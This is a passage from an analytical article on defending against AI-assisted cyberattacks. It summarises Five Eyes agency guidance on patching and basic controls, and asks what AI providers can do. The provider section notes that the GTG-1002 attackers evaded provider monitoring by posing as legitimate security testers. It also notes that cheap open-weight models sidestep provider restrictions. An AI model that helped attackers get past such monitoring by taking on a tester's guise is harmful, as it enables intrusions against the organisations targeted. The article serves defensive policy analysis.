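Government security agencies don't sell products, but they do have an interest in protecting their budgets. On 22 June 2026, three weeks before Check Point's report, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement for business leaders. The acting head of CISA was among the signatories.

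The agencies agree with Check Point that the problem is urgent and that defenders should use AI, which they say can help organisations find flaws earlier, monitor unusual behaviour and respond faster. But they put getting the basics right first, writing that "success will not come from having the most tools". They tell organisations to assume that breaches will occur, test their response plans and concentrate on fast containment and recovery. This advice is more practical than Check Point's emphasis on prevention, because an organisation that has rehearsed disconnecting a machine can do it faster whether or not AI is involved.

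The agencies' national guidance is more specific:

- **Britain.** The NCSC expects a "patch wave", a rush of fixes for flaws that AI has helped find. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that it advises updating devices at the edge of the network first and then working inwards.
- **Australia.** According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends regular checks of core controls, prompt updates and fewer systems exposed to attack. It also suggests using AI to find and protect weak systems.
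- **New Zealand.** The country's own NCSC, in *Frontier AI* (2026), says effective security controls remain the best line of defence as AI finds more flaws. In *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), it had already told defenders to look for places where AI could help them.

Updating systems at the edge of the network first would have helped against the marimo attack, but updates alone would not have stopped the FortiGate attacker from guessing passwords. The British NCSC's broader advice covers both. According to Computer Weekly, it tells security chiefs to focus on basic measures that limit the damage however a breach begins. It also suggests certification under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme that covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, control of user accounts and protection against malware. The NCSC also asks technology firms to use memory-safe programming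 methods, which rule out a common class of flaws and would reduce the number of fixes customers have to install.

The case for AI in defence also comes from outside the companies that sell it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for urgent repairs to the flaws that frontier models reveal, followed by AI defences that watch constantly and fix new weaknesses before attackers use them. The order matters because an organisation that buys the defences but leaves an old flaw open is relying on its software to catch every attacker who tries to exploit that flaw.

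### What AI providers can do

Anthropic's monitoring uncovered GTG-1002, yet the report's recommendations are addressed to security chiefs and ask nothing of AI providers.

Providers can close attackers' accounts, warn the organisations under attack and share indicators of compromise. Warnings help most when they arrive early, and Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice GTG-1002. But a provider that blocked every suspicious request to stop attacks sooner would also hinder legitimate testers, who are trying to find flaws before criminals do. Testers type many of the same instructions as attackers, and the GTG-1002 attackers pretended to be testers. Checking testers' identities and giving them separate access would reduce this problem.

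Abuse of stolen accounts is easier to stop. Check Point Research describes a stolen key to Google's Gemini that led to about $82,000 in charges in two days. A provider could pause a key when its use suddenly jumps, or let customers set a firm spending limit. These measures would work better against heavy use than against an attacker who sends a few instructions a day.

Providers can also give software makers early access to their strongest models, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, so makers can fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. This advantage may not last long. CyberScoop reports that the Five Eyes agencies expect advanced hacking abilities to be widely available within a year, despite providers' restrictions. ASD points to research in which cheap open-weight models reproduced many of Claude Mythos's discoveries, and says it is no longer safe to assume attackers are many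 months behind. Reproducing a discovery can be much easier than making it if researchers already know which part of the code to examine. But as more capable models can be downloaded, providers' monitoring is likely to catch a smaller share of attackers.
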